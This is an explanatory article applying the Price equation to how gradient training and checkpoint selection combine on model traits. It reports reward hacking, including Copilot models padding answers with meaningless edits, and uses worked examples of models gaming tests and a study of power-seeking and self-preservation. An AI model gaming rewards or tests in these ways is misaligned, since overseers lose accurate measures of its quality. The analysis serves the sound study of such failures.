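# How training on single examples and selection among whole models reinforce or oppose each other

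## Two scales of training pressure: single examples and whole models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs by some measure. Two processes determine which weights people end up using. An algorithm changes the weights a little after each small batch of examples, and people or programs compare whole models and keep some of them. Evolutionary biologists have long studied a similar case, where individuals change during their lives while selection acts between them. One of their tools, the Price equation, splits the change in a trait's average value across a population into a part due to selection and a part due to change within the population's members.

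### How training changes one model

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. For a language model it is usually large when the model gave little probability to the word that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. With weights $\theta$, loss $L$ and a small step size $\eta$, the learning rate:

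$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

One example gives only a noisy estimate of the right direction for changing the weights, so the algorithm averages over a mini-batch, often a few dozen examples or more, before each step. The per-example signal is the change one example makes to the weights through that average.

Many tasks have no single right output to compare with. For these, developers score the model's outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score, called a reward, may come from a unit test, another model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Errors in a reward model can grow during this stage. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) links this growth to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

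*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the first phase of the project, each step of reinforcement learning used 64 tasks. The model wrote eight responses to each task, and each response received a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing. A response's weight in the update is its reward minus a baseline computed from the responses to the same task. Suppose six of the eight responses pass and the baseline is the average reward, 0.75. Each passing response then has a weight of +0.25 and each failing one −0.75, so the step makes passing responses more likely. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The developers therefore skipped tasks that the model almost always passed, along with those it failed too often.

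### Choosing among models

A training run is one execution of this procedure with particular settings. During the run, software periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A population is a set of checkpoints, runs or agents from which someone keeps or copies some members and drops others. A learner is a member that is still training. Selection determines which checkpoints are kept or copied, but it doesn't change their weights.

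The frequent updates inside each learner form the inner loop, and the slower selection among learners forms the outer loop. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues automated both loops at once in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They replaced weak learners with copies of strong ones while training continued, and called the result a "two-timescale learning system".

Training on single examples and selection among whole models often use different scores. One reason is that an ordinary gradient step needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change, and accuracy doesn't change smoothly because each answer is either right or wrong. Selection needs only a number to rank models by. Developers can therefore train on a smooth substitute and select on something closer to what they want. Both scores are still measurable proxies for the property people care about, and they can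 fail in different ways.

### One model's path to release

For the Copilot model, selection began with the data. The developers had too few examples with several edits in sequence, so they used their strongest existing model to extend single-edit examples and discarded extensions that failed validity checks. They also used a language model to filter for quality. They then did 15 runs of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, in this case 17,454 of them. They carried one checkpoint forward, which had to score acceptably on benchmarks, place insertions correctly in cases from internal testing, and average about 1.3 edits per response.

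Reinforcement learning took 173 runs in the first phase. By late in that phase, the developers were testing a checkpoint every 100 steps on 19 cases built from earlier failures, then testing more closely spaced checkpoints around the promising ones, sometimes every ten steps. The checkpoints they kept went on to four larger benchmarks, then to internal use and human evaluation, and finally to A/B tests, which give some randomly chosen users the new model and others the current one. Fourteen candidates reached A/B tests before the company shipped one. It came from step 690 of its run, and scores on the 19 cases rose and fell between neighbouring checkpoints.

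Training on single examples happens far more often than selection among whole models. The shipped model went through 2,690 reinforcement-learning steps of 512 responses each, or roughly 1.4 million graded responses, while the A/B tests compared fourteen models.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another pipeline in unusual detail. It covers a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and checkpoints are public. Selection happens at much the same places.

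| What the developers chose among | Copilot editing model, first phase | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Eight per task, each with reward 0 or 1 | Up to 16 per prompt in one coding dataset, kept if they passed tests |
| Checkpoints | 19 cases first, then larger benchmarks | Benchmark suite, then informal "vibe-test" questions |
| Runs with different settings | 15 supervised runs, 173 reinforcement-learning runs | Four learning rates in the 32B model's supervised stage |
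| Candidate releases | 14 models in A/B tests, one shipped | Best reinforcement-learning run, extended from 750 to 2,300 steps for version 3.1 |

Choosing among sampled responses belongs to the inner loop, because it takes effect by changing a model's weights. *Marathoner* (2026) ran a strong model on about 53,000 tasks in three different agent set-ups, kept the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test, and trained a smaller model on those. The other choices in the table act on whole models.

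The outer loop also sometimes combines models instead of selecting one. Olmo 3's supervised checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. For the earlier OLMo 2, developers tried several orderings of the data late in base training. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter model comes from a single ordering, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are merges of models trained on different orderings.

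Each choice also inflates the score it is based on, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures this effect in one set of reinforcement-learning experiments. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, instead of using one checkpoint at a fixed training length, raised average scores by 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new ones, without any change to the models.

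### Early stopping: a first case of opposition

Given enough steps, a large network can lower its training loss by memorising its examples, including their accidental details. Past some point, this makes it perform worse on new data, which is called overfitting. The common remedy is early stopping. Developers set aside a validation set of examples that are never used in a gradient step, and measure the error on it at each checkpoint. They stop training once that error has not improved for a fixed number of checks (the "patience") and keep the checkpoint with the lowest error. The figures below are invented.

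| Checkpoint (invented data) | Training error | Validation error | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 3 | 12% | 21% | 9 |
| 4 | 6% | 23% | 17 |
| 5 | 2% | 27% | 25 |

The gap can serve as a rough measure of memorisation, and training widens it from each checkpoint to the next. With a patience of two, training ends at checkpoint 5 and the developer keeps checkpoint 3, with a gap of 9 points instead of 25. Checkpoint 3 still has some memorisation, and more than checkpoint 1, but the developer chooses it because its validation error is lower.

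In real runs, whether selection opposes memorisation can depend on the validation score. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They tracked perplexity, which is high when a model finds the reference solution improbable. Perplexity kept falling on the training problems, but on test problems it fell and then rose, while the share of correct final answers held steady. Choosing by validation perplexity gave the checkpoint from epoch 2, and choosing by validation accuracy gave the one from epoch 9. The later checkpoint did slightly better on problems like those in training (53.0% against 51.7%) and worse on unfamiliar ones (67.9% against 70.6%). Selection by perplexity therefore opposed memorisation in this run, while selection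 by accuracy allowed it. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) reports the same divergence for a classifier of Turkish text, and kept the checkpoint with the best classification score although validation loss had started to rise.

Selection can also come too late to prevent memorisation. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that much of the memorisation happened before validation perplexity reached its best value. Stopping training when a direct measure of overlap with the training text crossed a threshold reduced memorisation more than stopping at the best perplexity.

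No validation score seems to be a safe default either. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) varied the training loss, the validation score and the final metric separately across 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, and found no validation score that was best everywhere. The ranking of scores often changed when the score used to rank checkpoints also decided when to stop training. A stopping rule both ranks the checkpoints and determines which ones will exist.

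### Reinforcement and opposition

A trait is any measurable property of a model, such as the share of coding tasks on which it games the tests. The two scales reinforce each other on a trait when gradient steps and selection both raise it or both lower it, and they oppose each other when one raises it and the other lowers it. If one of them doesn't change the trait, they neither reinforce nor oppose each other. The answer depends on the trait and the scores used, as the maths run shows, so it makes little sense to ask whether training and selection agree in general.

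Whether the two scales reinforce or oppose each other matters most for traits that nobody intended, such as flattering users. Such a trait can spread because it raises the proxy used at one scale, and what happens next depends on whether it also raises the proxy used at the other. In the Copilot project, developers wanted more multi-edit responses and added a bonus for them to the reward, but models learned to pad their answers with meaningless edits such as trivial comments. Across nine candidates with the bonus and nine without, the median number of edits per response was 1.41 against 1.33, while the median acceptance rate from an offline judge was 30.7% against 34.4%. The groups were small and differed in other ways, and the developers made no statistical claim, but they removed the bonus. The per-example reward favoured padding, while the comparison of whole models counted against it.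 If the offline benchmark had also rewarded the number of edits, padding would have gained at both scales.

When the same judge guides both training on single examples and selection among whole models, a consistent flaw in its judgement could realistically push both the same way. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes using a general-purpose reasoning model as judge in the reward, the data filters and the offline benchmarks. Flattery could spread in a similar way if the people who rate single answers and the people who compare whole models both enjoy being agreed with.

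Selection gives limited protection against flaws from training, because it can only choose among the models that training has produced. In the project's second phase, one code-duplication failure appeared in every checkpoint the developers evaluated, so choosing a different one could not have removed it. They shipped the model after judging the impact limited. Selection also needs a score that measures the trait. In the first phase, two candidates met all the quantitative criteria, including A/B tests, before further testing revealed misplaced insertions, duplicated code and overly frequent suggestions. The developers then added corrected examples and an extra grader to reinforcement learning to address the misplaced insertions, and built the 19 screening cases for choosing checkpoints, so that training and selection both worked against the same flaw.

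### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show how the two scales combine. Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions and which quantities they would need to measure, but not the values of those quantities in a real model. In a simulation, they know every rule, so they can establish that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect, though not that large networks behave that way. In experiments on real networks, they can change the selection rule, hold the training fixed and compare the results. This gives more direct evidence of how large networks behave, although the models tested are usually far smaller than commercial ones.

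Observational studies cover the systems people actually use, but they support weaker claims about cause. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows one unintended trait, the pursuit of means such as power or self-preservation, across 16 checkpoints of a single Olmo 3 model, using the same 76 tasks each time. Public checkpoints make such work possible, and more developers now release them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with one for every training stage. However, these checkpoints come from the development of the selected model, and a study of selection also needs the rejected ones. The Copilot project does report on its rejected candidates, but they often differed from one another in several respects at once, and the developers treat comparisons between them as descriptive.

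## Theory: the Price equation and its two-level form

A population of models can become more likely to game tests because training changed the models, or because someone kept the ones that game tests more. Usually both happen at once, and we can't tell from the average rate of gaming alone how much each contributed. The Price equation splits the change in that average exactly into a part due to training and a part due to selection.

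In *Selection and Covariance*, George Price (1970) gave a formula for how selection changes the frequency of a gene, and noted that the same mathematics applies to other kinds of selection. His example was a course in which a student's chance of passing depends on IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish. If the course also changes IQs, the calculation needs another term. It also needs this term for learners, because they keep training while someone chooses among them.

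Price extended the equation to groups in 1972, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed that version in 1975. Price's most general account of selection was published in 1995, twenty years after his death. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank had found the manuscript among Hamilton's papers, as he recounts in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012).

### From a change in an average to two terms

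Suppose checkpoint $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of a population and has trait value $z_i$, such as the percentage of tasks on which it games the tests. After a round of copying and training, $q_i'$ is the share of the new population that descends from checkpoint $i$, and $z_i'$ is the average trait value of those descendants. They count as descendants even if training has made them very different from checkpoint $i$.

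The fitness of checkpoint $i$ is $w_i = q_i'/q_i$, the factor by which its share grew or shrank. The new shares add up to one, so average fitness is one. Writing $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$ for the change between a checkpoint and its descendants, the change in the population's average is:

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

Collecting the parts that don't involve $\Delta z_i$ gives:

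$$\Delta\bar z = \Big(\sum_i q_i w_i z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i\Big) + \sum_i q_i w_i\,\Delta z_i$$

If $\mathrm{E}$ stands for the average over the original population, the bracket is $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \mathrm{E}(z)$. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, here $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \mathrm{E}(w)\mathrm{E}(z)$. Since $\mathrm{E}(w) = 1$, the bracket equals that covariance, and the result is the Price equation:

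$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two parts selection and transmission. The selection term is positive when checkpoints with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. The transmission term is the average change in the trait within lineages, weighted by each checkpoint's fitness. That change comes mostly from training. A checkpoint that leaves no copies has a fitness of zero, so later changes to it don't affect the total.

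The derivation uses only definitions, so the equation holds for any population but, as its critics stress, predicts nothing on its own. A developer can either work out a result from assumed rules of copying and training, or calculate the two terms afterwards from records of which checkpoint came from which.

### Four checkpoints and an audit

In an example with invented numbers, four checkpoints game the tests on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of tasks, an average of 25%. A developer audits them and makes four copies in all, so the number of copies each checkpoint gets is also its fitness. The copies then train further.

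| Case | Copies of the 10, 20, 30 and 40% checkpoints | Points that training adds | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against gaming, even training | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | −7.5 | +10 | +2.5 |
| Audit in favour of gaming, even training | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | +7.5 | +10 | +17.5 |
| Audit against gaming, uneven training | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 20, 10, 10, 0 | −7.5 | +15 | +7.5 |

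When the audit works against gaming, the copies start at 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Their average is 17.5%, which is 7.5 points below the original. Training then adds 10 points to each copy, which raises the average to 27.5%. Training and selection oppose each other here, and training has the larger effect.

An audit could also favour gaming, for instance if it used the same tests that the models had learned to game. The copies would then start at an average of 32.5% and end at 42.5%. Training and selection would reinforce each other, and the average would rise seven times as much as when they opposed each other.

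With uneven training, the developer makes the same choice as in the first row and the selection term is still −7.5, yet the average rises by three times as much. The audit kept the checkpoints that training was about to worsen most. This isn't far-fetched, because a checkpoint that games few tests may simply not have discovered how yet. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits the transmission term in a way that isolates this effect:

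$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z) = \operatorname{Cov}(w, \Delta z) + \mathrm{E}(\Delta z)$$

The plain average of the four training gains is 10 points. The other 5 come from the covariance between fitness and gain. To calculate this split, the developer has to know how much the dropped checkpoint would have changed with further training, but developers normally stop training a checkpoint once they drop it.

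The extra 5 points can also be counted in the selection term instead of the transmission term. Frank's 2012 paper gives an alternative form, $\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z') + \mathrm{E}(\Delta z)$, which measures selection on the trait after training. With uneven training, the selection term becomes −2.5 and the transmission term +10. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers this version because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term, while Frank sees a use for both. The original form suits a developer who copies checkpoints and then trains the copies, and the alternative suits one who trains first and then audits the results. A report of how much selection reduced gaming is therefore incomplete if it omits whether gaming was measured before or after training.

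### Variation, balance and luck

Price also wrote the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) = \beta\,\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope of the best-fitting straight line for fitness against the trait. In the audit against gaming, each extra percentage point of gaming goes with 0.06 fewer copies, and the variance of the four rates is 125, so the product is −7.5. As Gardner explains, the slope gives the right answer even if the points lie far from the line.

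If all four checkpoints gamed the tests on 25% of tasks, the variance among them would be zero, so an audit that copied some checkpoints and dropped others could not change the average. The code-duplication failure in the Copilot project was an example of this.

Selection and training may reach a balance when they oppose each other. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) treats many biological problems this way. In the textbook case, mutation creates new copies of a harmful gene variant at rate $\mu$, and selection removes them with strength $s$. In the simplest model, the variant's frequency settles at about $\mu/s$, so it becomes rare but never disappears. An unintended trait in a population of models could persist in the same way, at a level where each audit removes as much as training adds.

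Frank's formula for the variance at balance is the size of the transmission term divided by the strength of selection. In the example with even training, this variance is 10/0.06, or about 167. The checkpoints have a variance of only 125, so at that strength of selection they are too similar for the audit to cancel the training. The balance can shift from round to round because copying and training also change how much the checkpoints differ.

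Neither term identifies a cause. If the audit measured only speed, and the checkpoints that gamed fewer tests happened to be faster, the selection term would still be −7.5. The term also includes the effects of luck, because fitness counts the copies a checkpoint actually got, and a noisy audit of four checkpoints could easily favour a low-gaming one by chance. Gardner describes one remedy, which is to define fitness as the number of copies a member would get on average over all possible outcomes. For checkpoints, that would mean repeating the audit many times or modelling its noise.

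### Groups within the population

Developers often choose at two levels, between runs and between checkpoints of the same run. Price and Hamilton saw that the equation can handle such nesting by applying to itself. If each member of the population is a group, then $\Delta z$ for that group is itself a change in an average, and the Price equation divides it again. With groups $g$ and members $j$ of each group, the full expression is:

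$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(\bar w_g, \bar z_g) + \mathrm{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Cov}(w_{j|g}, z_{j|g})\big] + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The bars mark group averages, $j|g$ means member $j$ of group $g$, and $\mathrm{E}_g$ is an average over the groups. The covariance of group averages is selection between groups. The averaged covariance is selection within them, and the last term is the change in the members themselves. (The formula assumes groups of equal weight and an overall average fitness of one.)

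The two levels of selection can conflict. Suppose the four checkpoints are split into two runs. A developer favours the run that games fewer tests overall, but within each run prefers the checkpoint with the higher benchmark score, which also games more tests.

| Run | Gaming rates | Copies | Run's average rate | Run's average fitness | Selection within the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20% | 1, 2 | 15% | 1.5 | +2.5 |
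| B | 30%, 40% | 0, 1 | 35% | 0.5 | +2.5 |

Selection between the runs contributes −5 points and selection within them +2.5, for a total of −2.5. In both runs, the checkpoint that games more is copied more, but copying lowers the population's average. Someone who examined each run separately would wrongly conclude that selection was making the problem worse. If training then adds 10 points to every copy, the average still rises by 7.5.

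Gardner notes that the equation gives no reason to expect either level to dominate in such conflicts. Biologists once assumed that the group's interests always prevail. The equation also doesn't determine what counts as a group. Frank points out that the mathematics works for any grouping, including ones with no biological meaning. For example, grouping checkpoints by the first letter of their file names would give an equally exact but useless result. Runs make better groups because their checkpoints share settings and a history.

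### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank's 2025 paper on algorithmic learning uses the Price equation to write natural selection and the training of a neural network in the same form:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

- $\bar\theta$ is the average of the parameters, which is Frank's word for any values that learning or selection changes. They can be traits or network weights.
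- $\mathbf{f}$, the force, is how steeply fitness rises with each parameter when the others stay fixed.
- $\mathbf{M}$, the metric, rescales the force. In a population it is the table of variances and covariances of the parameters.
- $\mathbf{b}$, the bias, covers changes in the parameters themselves. Its standard form is $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}$, where $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is the average change, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the slope of fitness against the change, and $\mathbf{C}$ is the variance of the changes.
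- $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise that averages zero.

With the gaming rate as the only parameter, the uneven-training case has $\mathbf{M} = 125$ and $\mathbf{f} = -0.06$, so the selection term $\mathbf{Mf}$ is −7.5. The training gains have a variance of 50 and a slope of 0.1, so $\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol{\beta} = 5$. Adding the average gain of 10 gives a bias of 15.

The same expression can also describe a single model. As the members of a population become more alike, the slope of fitness becomes a gradient, and the variances shrink towards zero, so they can no longer supply the metric. In plain gradient descent, the metric is a constant, the learning rate, and the force is the negative gradient of the loss, so $\mathbf{Mf}$ is an ordinary gradient step. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, is part of the bias. The optimiser Adam also uses momentum, but its metric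 adapts to each weight.

A gradient step is therefore part of the bias when the subject is a population of learners, and part of the force when the subject is one learner. Frank's hierarchical law has a place for both levels:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \underbrace{\mathbf{M}_B\mathbf{f}_B}_{\text{selection between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}(\mathbf{M}_g\mathbf{f}_g)}_{\text{change within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{b}_B + \mathrm{E}(\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_g)}_{\text{bias}}$$

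The subscript $B$ means "between groups". $\mathbf{M}_B$ holds the variances and covariances of the group averages, and $\mathbf{f}_B$ is the slope of average group fitness against those averages. $\mathbf{M}_g$ and $\mathbf{f}_g$ are the same quantities within group $g$. The bias has a part common to all groups, $\mathbf{b}_B$, and a part specific to each, $\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_g$. $\mathrm{E}$ averages over the groups. Frank leaves out the noise for simplicity.

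In the example with two runs, $\mathbf{M}_B$ is 100 and $\mathbf{f}_B$ is −0.05, so the between-run term is −5 points. Within each run, the variance is 25 and the slope is +0.1, so the within-run term is +2.5 points.

In a population of learners, each learner corresponds to a group. $\mathbf{M}_g\mathbf{f}_g$ is the gradient step in the learner's inner loop, and $\mathbf{M}_B\mathbf{f}_B$ is selection among learners in the outer loop. If we ignore bias, the two loops reinforce each other on a parameter when its components in $\mathbf{M}_B\mathbf{f}_B$ and the average of $\mathbf{M}_g\mathbf{f}_g$ have the same sign, and oppose each other when the signs differ.

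### Many inner updates for each outer one

For $K$ inner updates per outer update, Frank writes the change within a group as a sum:

$$\bar w_g\,\Delta\bar\theta_g = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbf{M}_g^{(k)}\mathbf{f}_g^{(k)} + \mathbf{b}_g^{(k)}\right)$$

Each update $k$ has its own metric, force and bias, because the gradient changes as the weights move. When the Copilot developers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, $K$ was 100. Suppose each step adds 0.1 points of gaming and each audit removes 7.5 points. A hundred steps then add 10 points, which is more than an audit removes, while an audit every 75 steps would remove exactly what the steps added. This assumes that the checkpoints differ as much at every audit as at the first.

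Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, models the effect of timing in a population of organisms. Members of a group compete for shared resources. A member that competes harder gets a larger share, but hard competition wastes resources and weakens the whole group against other groups. The fitness of a member with competitiveness $x$, in a group with average competitiveness $y$, is:

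$$w = \frac{x}{y}(1-y)^s$$

The exponent $s$ is how often groups compete with each other, relative to how often members compete inside them. The level of competitiveness that selection favours is:

$$z^* = \frac{1-r}{1-r+rs}$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the trait's variance that lies between groups. In the example with two runs, that fraction is 100 out of 125, or 0.8. Putting $r = 0.8$ into the formula gives a competitiveness of 0.20 when both kinds of competition are equally frequent. It rises to 0.71 when competition between groups is a tenth as frequent, and to 0.96 when it is a hundredth as frequent. The model contains no gradient steps, so these values don't apply to neural networks, but the direction of the effect probably does. The more updates a learner goes through between audits, the less the audits can hold back a trait that training favours.

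A long period of selection within groups can also use up the variation that selection between groups depends on. In Frank's example of a virus, faster-growing mutants can take over inside every host during a long infection, even if a single strain founds each infection. The hosts then carry similar viruses, and selection between hosts has few differences to act on. Learners that train for a long time on the same flawed reward might likewise all find the same way to exploit it, leaving the developer with no exploit-free model to copy.

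The trait also rises and falls within each cycle, so its measured value depends on when it is measured. In one of Frank's simulations, average competitiveness rose by about 20% during the first phase within groups, then fell by about 40% when the groups competed. In the audit against gaming with even training, average gaming is 25% before copying, 17.5% just after it and 27.5% once the copies have trained. A company that measured gaming only right after each audit would report the lowest figure of the cycle.

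### Passing on trained weights or only the starting point

In the audit examples, the copies inherit whatever the checkpoint has learned. Other procedures train a learner, judge the result, and discard the trained weights. Frank calls learning heritable when the next round begins from what the learner has learned, and nonheritable when it begins from the learner's original starting point. Learning in most animals is nonheritable. What an animal learns can help it have more offspring, but the offspring inherit its genes, not its knowledge.

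When learning is not heritable, fitness depends on the trained state $\theta + \Delta_\tau\theta$, where $\theta$ is the starting point and $\Delta_\tau\theta$ is the change over a training period $\tau$. Descendants start again from $\theta$, so training adds nothing to the transmission term for the starting points. It affects them only through selection, by changing their relative fitness.

If the learning is heritable in the earlier example of the audit against gaming with even training, the next round begins with an average gaming rate of 27.5%, and another 10-point increase from training would bring it to 37.5% before the next audit. If the learning is nonheritable, the next round begins from copies of the original starting points, at 17.5%, and training brings the rate back to 27.5%. Nonheritable learning stops gaming from building up across rounds, but it doesn't protect the people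 who use the trained models, because they still get the effects of a full training period.

Frank argues that the two kinds of learning lead to different kinds of search. Nonheritable learning favours starting points from which a learner improves quickly, and it can make a hard search much easier, as Hinton and Nowlan showed in a simulation. Heritable learning builds up a solution to the problem at hand.

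In several machine-learning procedures, the changes made by training are nonheritable. Fernando and colleagues evolved a population of networks that inherited their starting weights, their learning rate and the method for calculating their performance. Each network trained for a fixed number of gradient steps, and its final performance determined how much its inherited values contributed to the next generation. Model-agnostic meta-learning is similar but uses a single set of starting weights. The algorithm trains on a task from those weights, measures the final performance, and calculates how a change in the starting weights would have altered it. It then adjusts the starting weights and discards the trained ones. Many searches for hyperparameters, the settings that control training, also keep the settings and discard the models.

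Population-based training is heritable because a strong learner's current weights replace those of a weak one. Frank also counts some methods that train only one model. The look-ahead optimiser stores a copy of the weights, trains for several steps, moves the stored copy part of the way towards the result, and starts again from there. Deep Q-networks, which learn to choose actions, train one network against predictions from a frozen second network and periodically copy the trained weights over the frozen ones. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from several points late in training, fits less closely. As Frank notes, the averaging normally happens once, at the end, so it has no repeated outer loop.

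Developing a commercial model can involve both kinds of inheritance. When the Copilot developers carried one supervised checkpoint into reinforcement learning, they passed on trained weights. If developers instead try several learning rates on small models, delete those models and train a large one at the best rate, they pass on only a setting. Starting afresh removes flaws in the deleted weights, but not flaws that come from the settings. If padded answers earn a higher reward, each new model trained on that reward is likely to learn padding again.

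## Theory and measurement: how signals from single examples add up or cancel

The transmission term of the Price equation represents training as one number per lineage. That number is a total over training examples, and some examples in a mini-batch may raise a trait while others lower it.

### How one step changes a trait

Let $z(\theta)$ be a trait as a function of the weights, such as the probability that a model games a test. Its gradient $\nabla z$ points in the direction that raises the trait fastest. Let $u_i$ be example $i$'s part of the update, which is the negative gradient of its loss divided by the number of examples in the batch. The step moves the weights by $\eta\sum_i u_i$, so for a small step the trait changes by:

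$$\Delta z \approx \eta \sum_i \nabla z \cdot u_i$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. An example with a positive product raises the trait, and one with a negative product lowers it. Examples whose products have the same sign reinforce each other on the trait, and those with opposite signs cancel. Here is an invented case with only two weights and a trait gradient of (1, 2):

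| Example | Its part of the update | Product with the trait's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 |
| C | (1, −2) | −3 |

The products add up to 2, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the trait rises by 0.02. C's effect on the trait exactly cancels A's. But the inner product of A's and C's updates is positive (3), so a step on either example would also lower the loss on the other. Two examples can therefore lower each other's loss even when they have opposite effects on a trait that nobody is training for.

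The formula is an approximation that holds while steps are small enough that the gradients barely change. Adam and similar optimisers rescale the gradients and add momentum, so for them the calculation must use the actual change in the weights.

Researchers compared gradients this way before large language models became common. In 2020 Satrajit Chatterjee proposed that networks generalise because gradient directions shared by many examples add up, while those peculiar to one example do not. In the same year Yu and colleagues defined two tasks as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. (The cosine is the inner product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from −1 to 1.) Their method removes the conflicting part of each gradient before taking the training step. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), large studies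 later found that ordinary training did as well as such methods once developers had tuned each task's weight.

### Measurements in language models

Most of the progress on individual examples can cancel out. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters on web text and tracked the loss $\ell_i$ on each token, meaning a word or part of a word. Their measure of cancellation is:

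$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

The measure $D$ is 0 when every token improves and approaches 1 when gains on some tokens offset losses on others. When progress slowed abruptly early in training, $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The share of change left after cancellation fell from 50% to 5%, which made progress ten times slower. The typical change per token also shrank, but this slowed progress by a factor of only 1.5. These figures compare checkpoints many steps apart, while the gradient analysis covers single steps, and Mircea and colleagues describe the link between the two as unfinished work.

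Reports of conflict between training objectives are harder to interpret, because two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time. *CORD* (2026) compares the gradient from reinforcement learning with the gradient from distillation, which trains a model to imitate another. In a small model learning to use a simulated shopping site, the two gradients conflicted (had a negative cosine) in 1,322 of 2,741 mini-batches, or 48.2%. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) gives a conflict ratio near 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These ratios alone are not evidence that the objectives oppose each other. The sizes of the cosines would be more informative, though they are noisy. In *GradAlign* (2026), two separate estimates of the same cosines had a correlation of only 0.30 with 32 sampled responses per problem, and 0.79 with 512.

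Reinforcement learning seems to cause less interference between tasks than imitation does. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several reasoning tasks in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains by imitation, lowered accuracy by an average of 23.1% relative to the original model, mostly because accuracy on logic fell from 31% to 9%. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy by 24.9%. They also trained the model on each task separately and compared the weight changes from different tasks. The cosine similarities were roughly 0.1 to 1 in size under supervised fine-tuning, with some negative, and around 0.00001 under reinforcement learning.

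Part of their explanation is simple algebra. The algorithm they used, GRPO, weights each response by its reward minus the average for the group of responses to the same prompt, as in the Copilot example, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting weights, called advantages and written $A_k$, add up to zero in each group. If each response's gradient consists of a part $c$ common to the group and an individual part $d_k$, then:

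$$\sum_k A_k (c + d_k) = c\sum_k A_k + \sum_k A_k d_k = \sum_k A_k d_k$$

Subtraction removes from the update whatever all the responses have in common, such as being in English. Supervised fine-tuning has no such subtraction, so the common parts remain and can conflict across tasks.

Learning can still transfer when the cosine between two updates is near zero. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning on maths alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%. The effect on a trait depends on the product of the update with that trait's gradient, which the cosine between two updates doesn't measure.

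Many responses to the same prompt give nearly duplicate training signals. In *BPPO*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of a set of school maths problems. Correct responses had similar gradients to one another, as did incorrect ones, while the similarity between correct and incorrect responses was low and negative. Some of that opposition may reflect the opposite signs of their advantages. Training on only the shortest correct and shortest incorrect response to each problem took about a fifth of the time and reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for training on all 16.

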